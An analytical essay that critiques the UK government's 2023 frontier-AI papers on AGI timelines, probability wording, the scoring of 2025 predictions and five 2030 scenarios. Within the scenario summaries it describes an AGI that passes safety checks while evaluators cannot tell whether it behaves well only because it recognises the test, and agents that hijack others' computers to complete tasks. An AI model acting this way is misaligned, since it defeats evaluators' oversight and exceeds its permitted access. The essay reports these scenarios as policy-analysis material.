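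GO-Science warned that such surveys could suffer from small samples, poor design and selection bias. It was less careful when it wrote that forecasters on some prediction platforms expected AGI "much sooner", because the forecasting question it cited was about the first "weakly general" AI system, which is a lower bar than AGI.

The range "2025 to 2070" depends only on the most extreme answers. It is not a probability distribution centred in the late 2040s, because the other answers could all be bunched at one end. Talking to more people can widen a range but never narrow it, whereas more data usually makes a statistical estimate more precise.

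The share of experts who expect AGI by a given date is not the probability that it will arrive by then, because the share depends on who is consulted. If 30 of 50 experts had named a date before 2040, GO-Science could have raised the share above 60% by inviting ten more people from AI companies, without any change in AI itself. The experts may also have been predicting different things, since GO-Science noted that their definitions of AGI varied. It also reported that several people at frontier laboratories considered some form of AGI "a possibility within 5-10 years". Someone who thinks the chance is 10% could agree with that, as could someone who thinks it is 90%.

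GO-Science would have had to fix one definition of AGI, ask each expert for the chance of AGI by several dates and combine the answers to get a probability. The result would still have depended on which experts it invited. A probability curve can represent the view that AGI may be impossible by levelling off below 100%. But the large surveys used a type of curve that always reaches 100% eventually, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledged. GO-Science's informal range therefore included a view that the more rigorous surveys could not represent.

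### Commercial interest and inside knowledge

Commercial interests are a reason to discount some of the early dates. Companies attract more investment and users when their prospects look good, and GO-Science judged these incentives "highly likely" to influence what people in the industry said, in private as well as in public.

The best answer to this warning is GO-Science's point, a few pages earlier, that people inside the companies may know more than outsiders about when their next models will arrive and what those models will be able to do. Outsiders had to work with little information about training data, few evaluation tools and no agreed way to measure progress.

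A developer who has seen early results from an unreleased model has an advantage in predicting the next year of AI progress. That advantage is much smaller for 2035 or 2040, because those forecasts depend on research nobody has done yet, but the developer's commercial incentive remains. It is reasonable to give insiders' forecasts a lot of weight for the next model and much less for AGI dates decades away.

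A forecaster's commercial interest doesn't show that the forecast is wrong, or even that money caused it. People who already expect AGI soon are more likely to join a company that is trying to build it. The AGI conference attendees in Müller and Bostrom's survey also gave early dates, and their choice of field probably explains this better than commercial interest does. Zhang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the dates given by academics and by others after controlling for other characteristics. But this is only weak evidence about frontier laboratories, because the survey's industry respondents came from many kinds of company.

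### Quantitative forecasting as "a limited tool"

GO-Science also called quantitative forecasting "a limited tool". It wrote that such forecasts rest on assumptions, can draw on too narrow a pool of expertise and often under- or overestimate technological progress. They may also leave out regulation, public acceptance and what people could achieve by combining AI systems.

These criticisms are fair, but most of them apply to any way of thinking about the future. Experts also make assumptions and leave things out in conversation, as do people who write scenarios, but a number makes the resulting error easier to see. An unbiased method should be expected to err in both directions, so it matters more whether the stated ranges are wide enough. Often they are too narrow, as in Epoch AI's projection of training compute for 2025.

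The studies that GO-Science cited are more favourable to forecasting than its paragraph suggests. Kott and Perconti (2018) scored forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020 and rated them quite accurate overall. GO-Science cited this study only to show that forecasting was widely used. Fye and colleagues (2013) compared forecasting methods and found quantitative forecasts more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts more accurate than long-range ones. GO-Science cited that study for the point about narrow expertise.

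Savage and colleagues (2021) give GO-Science more support, noting that experts' technology forecasts are often seriously overconfident. In their pilot study, forecasters briefed on policy, economic and social factors gave wider ranges than those who were not. This fits GO-Science's advice to combine numbers with qualitative insight. But the briefings produced better numerical forecasts, so the study is a reason to improve such forecasts rather than avoid them.

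Expert surveys are one source of numerical estimates, and Grace and colleagues asked why anyone should trust them. As a reason for doubt, they cited a long-running study in which political experts predicted events less accurately than crude statistical extrapolation did. In support of the surveys, they argued that long-run progress in many technologies has been surprisingly regular, and that the average of many predictions is usually more accurate than a random individual's.

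The surveys' record is mixed. Respondents in 2016 gave a 50% chance that AI would beat professional testers at all Atari video games by late 2033. A new sample in 2019 moved the date for a 50% chance to 2024, and DeepMind announced the result in March 2020, about half a year after most of that sample had answered. But the 2016 forecasts also implied that about four of the survey's milestones would be reached by the start of 2022, and only two were, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

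### How the forecasts have moved

The dates by which surveyed experts gave a 50% chance of human-level AI barely changed between 2016 and 2022. All the data behind DSIT's two claims predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

Katja Grace and a new group of colleagues ran the survey again in October 2023, the month the UK government published its papers. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), they reported that 2,778 researchers gave a 10% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, about twelve years earlier than in the 2022 survey. DSIT could not have known these results, but its claim about 2035 was already out of date as a summary of what researchers thought. The wording of the question still had a very large effect, as researchers gave a 50% date of 2116 when asked about the automation of all occupations.

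The most striking recent changes in forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research becomes automated during 2027. Its forecasts are the judgements of a few people who already expected fast progress, so they can't replace a survey, but the group publishes its reasoning and checks its results. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%.

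The group's dates then moved earlier three times in 2026. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The August change was small. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) also admitted that their original method had "huge weaknesses". It relied on METR's measure of task length, and nobody knew what length, if any, would correspond to an automated coder.

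The forecasts changed much more in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected this sooner than any of his co-authors, had given it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

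Their main new evidence was a METR study of Anthropic, and it bears on GO-Science's point about inside knowledge. METR is independent, but it spent 11 weeks looking at the company's internal data and interviewing staff, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. METR estimated that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's internal models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about how hard the tests were gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed that AI itself was now responsible for about 80% of the extra speed. Together these figures imply that AI has made progress

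$$1 + 0.8 \times (1.9 - 1) \approx 1.7$$

times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

This is much better evidence than an executive's remark about AGI, but it is still uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If AI's share were still 80%, its contribution would be about 1.2 to 2.6 times. METR concluded that changes in training compute could not explain the speed-up, but the public version of its report omits the evidence, so outsiders cannot check this. Lifland and colleagues also warned that they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors, though they thought errors very unlikely to undermine their main conclusions.

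Other forecasters have also changed their views. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, one of the eight reviewers of the 2023 discussion paper, now thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months and has called for a pause. The round-up also has a section on the many people who remain sceptical.

The 2016 respondents also estimated how long it would take to automate the job of AI researcher. Their median estimates ranged from 80 to 124 years, depending on where they had studied, and were two to three times as long as their estimates for surgeons. The AI Futures Project uses a somewhat different definition, but its forecast of 2027 is at least 69 years earlier than those estimates imply.

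## Words of probability and the dated predictions to 2025

Surveys and forecasting groups give dates and percentages, but in October 2023 the UK government expressed most of its own judgements in words such as "likely" and "almost certainly". Readers can check some of these judgements using the probability yardstick at the end of both annexes. Those in Annex B mostly covered only the period to 2025.

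### Where the yardstick comes from

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% |

Defence Intelligence (2023), part of the UK's military, says that in the early 2000s it developed a common yardstick for words of probability, and that analysts across government now use an updated version. This version is named after the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), a post that dates from 2005. Dhami and Mandel (2021) wrote in *Words or numbers?* that intelligence organisations adopted policies on communicating probability after the intelligence failure that led to the 2003 war in Iraq, and that virtually all of them chose standard phrases.

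According to the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), analysts express probability in words because most intelligence judgements don't rest on quantitative data, so a figure such as 55% could look more precise than it is. Attaching a range of probabilities to each word still makes a judgement specific enough for events to count for or against it.

The gaps between the bands have a similar purpose. Defence Intelligence wrote that the scale is not continuous "to avoid a false impression of accuracy". An analyst who can't tell a 19% chance from a 21% chance shouldn't have to worry about a boundary at 20%. But the gaps leave 30 percentage points of the scale without a term, so an analyst who thinks the chance is 22% has to round it to "highly unlikely" or "unlikely". In the 2025 version, "realistic possibility" stops just short of 50%, which leaves no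 term for an even chance.

A probability also doesn't show how good the evidence is. A 30% chance could come from a long run of similar cases or from an informed guess. The 2025 guidance therefore pairs the yardstick with a rating of high, moderate or low confidence, which depends on the information, the quality of the analysis and how fast the subject is changing. Neither annex has such ratings. In Annex B, the UK government warned of the "significant potential for technological surprise" but didn't separate its well-supported judgements from its weaker ones.

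DSIT used several of the yardstick's terms in the discussion paper but did not include the yardstick itself. It wrote that frontier AI "will almost certainly continue to lower the barriers to entry" for less sophisticated attackers, and cited Annex B in a footnote. Annex B makes this claim about generative AI, in an assessment that looks ahead only to 2025. DSIT changed the subject to frontier AI and gave no date. The claim could be true of generative AI but not of frontier AI, because a criminal may get more help from a cheap older model without safeguards than from the most advanced one. Readers had to follow the footnote to another document to learn that "almost certainly" meant at least 95%.

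### "Highly unlikely" in Annex A

The yardstick is most problematic in Annex A's summary. There GO-Science wrote that the evidence was insufficient to rule out an existential threat from future frontier AI, but that many experts saw this as "highly unlikely", which means 10–20% on the yardstick. An endnote defines existential risk as human extinction or societal collapse. The matching sentence in the body of Annex A uses the phrase "very low likelihood and few plausible routes to being realised", and "very low likelihood" is not a yardstick term.

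If GO-Science used the term in its graded sense, then many of the less worried experts put the chance of extinction or collapse between 10% and 20%. That would be a very alarming finding, yet the summary introduces it with "However". If GO-Science used the term in its everyday sense, the summary means roughly the same as the body text, which suggests a chance below 5% (a "remote chance" on the yardstick) and perhaps far below.

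The everyday reading is more probable, because GO-Science was reporting other people's opinions and did not mention asking them for percentages on this question. Also, people who see few plausible routes to an outcome don't usually give it a 10% chance. DSIT used similar language in the discussion paper when it reported that many experts thought the likelihood of losing control of AI was "very low".

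Still, reading the summary as 10–20% would be an understandable mistake. Officials who read intelligence assessments know to apply the yardstick, and GO-Science put it in the document. Under the UK government's *PHIA common analytical standards*, analysts should use the yardstick and explain any other probability wording. Annex A was not an intelligence assessment, so GO-Science may not have had to follow this rule.

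Annex A doesn't mark which uses of probability words are graded. The yardstick comes after the last numbered paragraph, with a heading but no explanation. Some uses look like graded judgements, such as "almost certain" for the improvement of frontier models. Others clearly aren't, such as GO-Science's description of language models as producing the most "statistically likely" sequence of words. It's harder to classify the uses in opinions that GO-Science attributed to unnamed people, such as the opinion that future models were "likely" to be good at manipulating users.

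The yardstick is also poorly suited to estimating the risk of extinction, because a 4% chance and a one-in-a-million chance both count as a "remote chance", although the first is 40,000 times the second. That difference hardly matters for most intelligence questions, but for extinction it could determine how much a government should spend on prevention.

### How readers understand the words

According to the official guidance, the yardstick's terms and ranges match an average reader's understanding as closely as possible. Researchers have tested similar scales and found that a scale printed separately from the text does little to help readers.

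Some of the best evidence on how people interpret words of probability comes from climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, defines "very likely" as above 90% and "unlikely" as below 33%. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a survey of 25 samples in 17 languages, with almost 11,000 valid responses. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability each one conveyed, with a lower and an upper bound. The researchers randomly gave some participants the IPCC's conversion table and showed others the numerical range beside the word every time.

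In every sample, people read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, the vast majority took "very likely" to mean around 70%. Putting the numerical range beside the word brought readers' interpretations closer to the IPCC's definitions, and for the most extreme terms it doubled the share of correct readings. It also made interpretations more similar across languages. Differences between languages are relevant to papers written for an international summit. *Lost in translation?*, which compared British and Chinese readers, found that the Chinese readers' interpretations were further from the IPCC's definitions and more varied.

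The IPCC's ranges overlap, which may have confused people. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) is closer to the UK case because it used the US intelligence scale, whose bands don't overlap. The researchers showed 924 people, just over half of them Australian, eight sentences from US intelligence reports and asked for the lowest, best and highest probability that the writers might have meant. Each person saw one of four formats, chosen at random.

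To score the answers, the researchers divided the overlap between a person's range and the official range by the total span of the two:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\min(U_1,U_2)-\max(L_1,L_2)}{\max(U_1,U_2)-\min(L_1,L_2)}$$

Here $L$ and $U$ are the lower and upper ends of each range. If someone reads "very unlikely" as 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 points they cover together, an overlap of 53%.

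| Format | Average overlap | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Link to the full scale | 39% | 64% |
| Range appears when the reader points at the word | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets after the word | 66% | 82% |

The link achieved little partly because only 47% of the people who had it opened the scale, on average for two of the eight sentences. Even among those who opened it, the average overlap was only 44%. Wintle and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Budescu's group in which a table did not help. Participants' best estimates fell inside the IPCC's ranges 21% of the time with words alone, 19% with a table and 30% with numbers in the text.

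Both annexes put the yardstick at the end, where readers have to go and find it, so they are most like the format with a link. Most readers probably understood the terms about as well as they would have without a yardstick. Writing "unlikely (25–35%)" in the text would have added a few characters each time.

The evidence better supports the official claim about the average reader. In Wintle and colleagues' experiment, the mean best estimate was 29% for "unlikely" and 73% for "likely", both within the UK's bands for those words. When "unlikely" appeared without a surrounding sentence, the mean was 22%, which falls in none of the UK's bands. But individual estimates for "unlikely" had a standard deviation of about 21 points, twice the width of the UK band, so a scale that fits the average reader can still mislead many people.

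People also took "almost certainly" to mean a lower probability than it does on the US scale. The UK government used that phrase ten times in Annex B, so some readers were probably left less sure than the government was.

Negative terms cause a further problem. Dhami and Mandel explain in their research review, *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers* (2022), that "unlikely" makes people think of an event not happening, whereas "a small probability" makes them think of it happening, even when the two phrases stand for similar numbers. In *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, Collins and Mandel (2019) also found that verbal probabilities conveyed implicit recommendations more clearly than they conveyed probabilities, and that numbers did the opposite. So when the government wrote in Annex B that generative AI was "unlikely to fully automate computer hacking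 by 2025", many readers would have taken it as reassurance, even though "unlikely" on the yardstick means a 25–35% chance, here of a drastic change within about two years.

These experiments are limited because the participants were members of the public, while the annexes were partly for officials, who may know the yardstick. But training doesn't solve the problem. Wintle and colleagues cite research showing that weather forecasters who had learned to link phrases to numbers were as inconsistent as other people when the context changed. *Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis* (Dhami, 2018) found that intelligence analysts also vary widely in the language they use for uncertainty.

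Adding numbers in brackets doesn't fully fix the problem either. In one study of the IPCC's scale that Dhami and Mandel cite, brackets raised agreement from 28% to 54%. Dhami and Mandel would prefer precise numbers. The usual objection, that numbers suggest false precision, is fair for "31%" but weak for "25–35%", because the government had already defined "unlikely" as that range. A Canadian intelligence unit put numbers beside its probability terms from 2004 to 2011, and its head reported that staff resisted at first and then got used to it.

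### How Annex B's predictions turned out

Annex B has more dated predictions than the other papers of October 2023, but the dates are imprecise. "By 2025" could mean by the start or the end of that year. The UK government also wrote of "the next 18 months", which ended in April 2025. The table uses the end of 2025, which gives the predictions the most time to come true.

| Possible event | Term in Annex B | Outcome by the end of 2025 |
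|---|---|---|
| AI development slows | Unlikely (25–35%) | Did not happen |
| Open-source models are more capable than the leading commercial ones | Highly unlikely (10–20%) | Did not happen |
| Generative AI fully automates hacking | Unlikely (25–35%) | Did not happen, on most readings |
| Developers release larger, better language models | Almost certain (95–100%) | Happened |
| Open-source models improve | Almost certain (95–100%) | Happened |
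| The race to build the best models intensifies | Almost certain (95–100%) | Happened |
| Less skilled attackers manage attacks that were beyond them | Almost certain (95–100%) | Happened in some cases |
| Criminals' use of AI makes scams, ransomware and similar crimes more frequent and sophisticated | Highly likely (80–90%) | Mixed, with AI's share unclear |
| Generative AI speeds up some related technologies, such as biotechnology | Realistic possibility (40–50%) | Probably happened, but hard to measure |

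**The pace of progress.** This was the best of the predictions, because plenty of people expected the opposite. By the end of 2025 it was clearly right. Epoch AI's capabilities index had begun rising faster in September 2024, when OpenAI released its first step-by-step reasoning models, and METR's task lengths were growing quickly too. In November 2024 several news outlets reported that larger pre-training runs were bringing smaller gains than developers had hoped, so someone who measured the pace only by those gains might have scored the prediction as wrong at the end of that year.

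The gap between open-source and commercial models narrowed a good deal. Meta's largest open model went from 70 billion parameters in July 2023 to 405 billion a year later. In January 2025, about four months after OpenAI first previewed o1, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open reasoning model that scored close to o1 on several maths and coding tests. But OpenAI had already announced a stronger model by then, and at the end of 2025 the most capable models were still closed ones from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. DeepSeek is also a company, so Annex B's contrast between open-source and commercial models was less clear than it seemed in 2023.

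Whether the prediction about hacking held depends heavily on the word "fully". AI took over a growing share of the work in some attacks during 2025. In November of that year, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign in which attackers had used its model for most of the work, while people still chose the targets and approved the main steps. The government did not say whether "fully automate computer hacking" meant replacing human hackers in general or carrying out a single attack from start to finish. AI was nowhere near the first, but the prediction came much closer to failing under the second.

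Anthropic's reports also support the prediction about less skilled attackers. In August 2025 the company described a person with little technical skill who had used its model to develop and sell ransomware. The prediction is much weaker than it sounds, because one such case is enough to make it true. The government gave no minimum number of attackers or amount of damage.

**Crime.** Internet crime losses reported to the FBI rose by about a third in 2024, to $16.6 billion, but the number of complaints fell slightly. Ransomware payments also fell by about a third that year, according to Chainalysis, a company that tracks cryptocurrency transactions. None of these figures separates crimes that involved AI from those that didn't, or shows what would have happened without AI. The prediction also covers several kinds of crime, and some rose while others fell.

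The weakest forecast in Annex B may be one with no probability term. The government wrote that risks to political systems would rise to 2025, "becoming as significant as digital risks". Dozens of countries held national elections in 2024, and researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, found no evidence that AI-generated disinformation had measurably changed the result of the US presidential election. Such effects are hard to measure, and a risk can be serious without doing visible harm in a given year. But the forecast is also hard to reconcile with Annex B's own summary, in which digital risks would have the highest impact to 2025.

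Several other statements can't be scored. The government wrote that criminals would be "less likely" to succeed in using AI to create novel malware, but not how likely, or less likely than what. Its statement that synthetic media "could" make up a large proportion of online content by 2026 is true whatever happened. The official guidance of 2025 warns against this kind of wording, giving the example of a claim that something "might" happen. The government also wrote three times that unforeseen threats or risks would almost certainly emerge. This warning is sensible, but no event could disprove it, because anyone who found no unforeseen threats by 2025 could have missed them.

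### Why so few events can't establish calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. The clearest failures in Annex B would be events that the government called "unlikely" or "highly unlikely" but that happened anyway. It gave those labels to three events, and none of them happened, so its record on them appears perfect.

On the yardstick, though, a perfect record was not what the government should have expected. Taking the middle of each band and treating the events as independent, the chance that none would happen was

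$$0.70 \times 0.85 \times 0.70 \approx 0.42$$

or between 34% and 51% across the full bands. A forecaster who gave each event a 5% chance would have expected the same result 86% of the time. The outcome therefore slightly favours the more confident forecaster, and hints that the government either overestimated these chances or didn't mean its words as literally as the yardstick implies. Three events are far too few to tell. If one of them had happened, that would have been no embarrassment either, since the expected number was about 0.75.

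The "almost certain" claims have the same problem. The phrase is used ten times, for about seven different claims. Suppose all seven came true. If each had a 95% chance, this would happen 70% of the time. If each had only an 80% chance, so that the government was badly overconfident, it would still happen 21% of the time. It would take 14 correct predictions in a row to bring that 21% below 5%. Ruling out a true rate of 90% in the same way would take 29 in a row, and even a forecaster whose true rate was 95% would manage that less than a quarter of the time.

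These sums are too generous because they treat the events as independent. Better models, stronger open-source models, a more intense race and more capable attackers all depend partly on AI continuing to improve, so they are closer to one successful prediction than to four. Some of the predictions were also very safe, such as that open-source models would get better, which nobody seriously doubted in October 2023. Adding predictions like that can improve any forecasting record.

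Vague wording also makes scoring less reliable, because the scorer has to decide what the predictions meant after seeing what happened. A strict reader could mark the hacking forecast as a near miss, and a lenient one could mark the crime forecast as a success. The government could have avoided most of this problem by writing, for example, that there was a 15% chance that an open-source model would have the top score on a named benchmark on 31 December 2025. A few dozen predictions like this, on subjects that don't all depend on the same trend, would have allowed at least a rough check.

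## How the five scenarios for 2030 were built

In Annexes A and C, GO-Science described five different versions of 2030. Growth trends, surveys and words of probability, by contrast, usually describe one expected future and how uncertain it is.

These five futures do not appear in the main discussion paper, where the UK government described a single line of progress. It said that AI had improved rapidly and would probably continue to do so for several years, that keeping up the pace after 2030 would probably need new approaches, and that advanced general-purpose agents might follow. The paper includes caveats at most of these steps but does not work out an alternative future. For example, it reports that some people thought the weaknesses of current models would permanently limit AI in certain applications, but it does not describe a world in which they are right. The body of the paper refers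 readers to Annex A only for more detail on capabilities such as computer vision and memory.

The five scenarios first appeared in the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI* (Annex A) as short stories, each followed by a few policy questions. Annex C, dated January 2024, has longer versions and explains how they were built.

### From 27 uncertainties to five stories

GO-Science combined expert workshops with general morphological analysis, a technique for problems with many interacting parts and few reliable numbers. An analyst lists the main parts of the problem and the possible states of each, then discards combinations of states that don't make sense. The acknowledgements in Annex C name 29 outside experts, six of them from Google DeepMind, and about 20 government departments and agencies.

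The team started with 27 "sub-uncertainties", ranging from shortages of compute to public sentiment and the level of conflict in the world. (The matching table in the PDF edition from the Government Office for Science has 29 entries, so the list probably changed after the first count.) It grouped them into five critical uncertainties, which are factors both important to the future of AI and highly uncertain. For each one it wrote two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030:

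| Critical uncertainty | One extreme | The other extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Gradual improvement, with humans overseeing systems that only respond to requests | An initial AGI that sets its own goals and improves itself |
| Ownership, access and constraints | Big technology companies own the models and control access | Start-ups and open-source developers matter more, and many models run locally |
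| Safety | Safety measures lag behind AI, including in some critical systems | Safety measures are reliable and keep pace |
| Level and distribution of use | Few attractive products, and negative public sentiment | AI is part of many daily activities, and sentiment is positive |
| Geopolitical context | More conflict, and countries regulate in different directions | Countries share resources and align their rules |

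GO-Science called this an "unrealistically binary simplification" and planned to add the complexity back later. The extremes also combine things that don't always occur together. At the "higher use" end, people and businesses use AI a lot, companies disclose that they use it, officials ask for the public's views, and the public is broadly happy. The scale therefore has no obvious place for a country where people rely heavily on AI but resent it.

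Two outcomes for each of five factors give $2^5 = 32$ combinations. To reduce that number, GO-Science compared every outcome with every other and looked for pairs that were particularly implausible or incoherent. It didn't publish the pairs it ruled out, so the following example is only an illustration.

Suppose the experts decided that open access could not occur alongside high global cooperation, because governments would struggle to enforce an agreement about models that anyone can copy. The other three factors can each take either value, so this pair occurs in $2^3 = 8$ of the 32 combinations, and removing those leaves 24. Suppose the experts also ruled out weak safety with high use, because people avoid products they don't trust. That pair also occurs in eight combinations, but two of them had already been removed, so 18 remain.

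GO-Science ended up with 13 combinations. Ruling out four of the 40 possible pairs can leave exactly that number, so a few judgements that outsiders can't check may have eliminated more than half of the possible combinations.

Experts then voted on the 13 to help choose five that were "sufficiently diverse and interesting". This is a sensible aim for a set of tests, but it is different from choosing the five most probable scenarios. Some of the choices conflict with the experts' own published views about which outcomes fit together best. The experts thought that low capability and low use each fitted best with open access and weak safety, but AI Disappoints combines them with tightly controlled access and fairly good safety. They also thought that high capability fitted best with controlled access, and the balance of expert opinion in Annex A was that open-source models would not catch up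 with the leading laboratories. In Unpredictable Advanced AI, however, open-source developers overtake those laboratories.

Both scenarios are coherent. A combination can be possible without being the best fit, and GO-Science gave reasons for both in the stories. But inclusion in the final five doesn't show that the experts thought a scenario especially likely.

### The five futures

In **Unpredictable Advanced AI**, conflict disrupts the supply of advanced chips in 2025, and only the big laboratories can afford what is left. Open-source developers turn to systems that need less computing power. Several well-known researchers join them because they worry about how much power a few companies have. In the late 2020s the open-source developers combine several narrower systems into agents that can plan and carry out long tasks with little help. The big laboratories need a few weeks to catch up,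 which is long enough for attackers to do serious damage. Some agents also cause harm by accident, for example by hijacking other people's computers to finish a task. The same tools help scientists develop vaccines and new materials for storing energy.

The version of this story in Annex C is slightly more alarming than the one in Annex A. In Annex A, intelligence services start to learn in 2030 that terrorist groups are trying to develop bioweapons with these tools. GO-Science added in Annex C that it seems "only a matter of time" before such a plot succeeds.

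**AI Disrupts the Workforce** describes harm from AI systems that mostly work as their operators expect. A worldwide shortage of data centres in 2025 pushes developers towards narrower AI that needs less compute. High inflation keeps labour expensive, so companies use the new systems, including robots and self-driving vehicles, to replace workers. By 2030 the worst effects are in a few sectors such as IT, accounting and transport, but unemployment and poverty have risen and the public backlash is strong. GO-Science used this scenario to argue that policymakers should pay attention to narrow AI as well as the most general models, and to economic effects as well as malfunctions and misuse.

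The AI **"Wild West"** scenario has many AI models, but they are only moderately capable. Start-ups, open-source developers, large companies and authoritarian states all supply AI, and it becomes very hard to monitor. Tools for phishing and identity theft appear on the dark web in 2025. By 2030 criminals can clone voices and faces cheaply, many people have lost money to fraud, and foreign states steal trade secrets on a large scale. The authorities struggle mainly with the volume and variety of misuse. New digital businesses do well, which partly makes up for jobs lost to automation.

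In **Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge**, a breakthrough in model design in 2025 restores confidence in rapid progress, and shortly before 2030 a large company launches a service it calls AGI. It can work on one task for days or weeks and seems able to do almost anything without specific training. Most people like AI by then, and some employers have shortened the working week. The system passes the agreed safety checks, but evaluators can't tell whether it behaves well in general or only because it recognises the test. Some researchers also fear that it could improve itself without control. GO-Science noted that some experts considered such outcomes implausible by 2030, while others found the scenario plausible enough to plan for.

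**AI Disappoints** begins with an "AI bust" in 2025. Companies delay several prominent products because of persistent errors, investors pull out, and there is a brief financial crisis. Money moves to fusion energy and quantum computing. By 2030 some partly autonomous agents exist, but only organisations that have overcome practical obstacles such as old IT systems can use them. Safety researchers benefit from the extra time. GO-Science noted that progress might resume in the 2030s, and asked whether the UK should keep up its AI skills and infrastructure through a slump.

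### The scores

GO-Science scored each scenario from 1 (low) to 5 (high) on each critical uncertainty. A score of 5 for access means access is open.

| Critical uncertainty | Unpredictable Advanced AI | AI Disrupts the Workforce | AI "Wild West" | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | AI Disappoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Access | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Safety | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
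| Use | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Global cooperation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Global cooperation never rises above 3, a middling level, in any of the five scenarios. In one of the main conclusions of Annex C, GO-Science called it "a consistent theme of the scenarios" that AI is harder to manage without global action, and recommended international collaboration as a step that governments would be unlikely to regret. The recommendation may well be right, but the scenarios are poor evidence for it because they include no highly cooperative world to compare with the others.

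Access is the only factor scored either 1 or 5 in every scenario, although the market was already mixed in 2023, when Meta was releasing its models openly. The score of 1 for AI Disappoints is also odd, because in that scenario slow progress at the big laboratories gives open-source developers a chance to catch up, which suggests at least a 2.

Safety also varies with access. Both scenarios with open access have safety scores of 1 or 2, and all three with controlled access score 4 or 5. An official testing a plan to restrict open models couldn't tell how much of this difference came from openness itself, because no scenario combines open access with good safety or controlled access with bad safety. GO-Science's experts thought that openness made misuse harder to control, which is a good reason to include an unsafe open scenario. They also pointed out that open models let more people look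 for faults, which officials could have explored with a safer open scenario.

The safety scores seem to reflect how safe the systems appear to most users, or how well they behaved until recently, more than how safe they are. Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge gets a 4, close to the end of the scale where safety measures reliably keep pace with AI, even though the main worry in that story is that they may have stopped keeping pace. AI Disrupts the Workforce gets a 5, although its companies use AI to make decisions about people without effective checks for bias.

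Three of the five scenarios score 4 or 5 for AI capability, and two of those score 5, which stands for an initial AGI. GO-Science attached no probabilities to the scenarios and chose them partly for being interesting, so this doesn't mean it gave highly capable AI a 60% chance. The scores are rough judgements, as are the ratings in Annex C of how widely different groups would adopt AI, which GO-Science derived from the stories rather than from a quantitative study.

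### Why none of the futures is a good one

GO-Science followed three stated principles. The scenarios had to be plausible, meaning that the experts generally felt they could happen and that each had a believable path from the present to 2030. They had to be "stretching", meaning uncomfortable enough to test government strategy and different from what policymakers normally expected. They also had to be "policy off", with no new intervention by the UK government.

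GO-Science concluded from the last principle that no scenario should be largely benign. Most of the experts thought governments would have to act to deal with the risks properly and secure the benefits. If good outcomes depend on new policies, scenarios that can't include new policies can't include good outcomes either.

The experts' view doesn't quite support this conclusion. They said that policy would be needed to mitigate the risks comprehensively, but a world could still turn out fairly well without it, through luck, cautious companies or technical problems that prove easier than expected. Officials could also use a scenario like that to test whether a strict new law would do more harm than good. GO-Science did include a "vision of a positive AI future", with higher productivity, more personal public services and faster medical research. But it is a list of possible benefits with no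 scores and no account of how the world got there, so officials can't use it as they would the five scenarios.

The principles also conflict a little. GO-Science wanted plausible worlds, but every scenario assumes that the government does nothing before 2030 to improve matters, which GO-Science itself called "implausible to imagine". The assumption makes much more sense if the scenarios are a baseline for judging policies than if they are forecasts of where Britain was heading. GO-Science warned readers that the harms in them were not inevitable.

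GO-Science did include some policy in the scenarios. In Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, the AGI-like system passes "agreed checks and guardrails", which GO-Science described elsewhere in Annex C as agreed by government and leading laboratories. The UK had no such regime in 2023.

### What all five take for granted

Behind the differences, GO-Science listed four "more certain" trends and told readers to assume that all of them were present to some extent in every scenario:

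- Frontier models continue to become more capable over the next few years.
- A few companies remain at or close to the frontier.
- AI makes existing harms such as disinformation worse.
- Machine learning spreads further through online services.

Models improve somewhat even in the AI Disappoints scenario, both before and after the bust. GO-Science was more definite about improvement in Annex C than in Annex A. In Annex A, it called improvement "almost certain" provided that developers still had the data, compute, funding and skills they needed. In Annex C, it discussed possible shortages and said that experts did not expect them to matter immediately, but it dropped the explicit condition and wrote that some improvement "looks certain".

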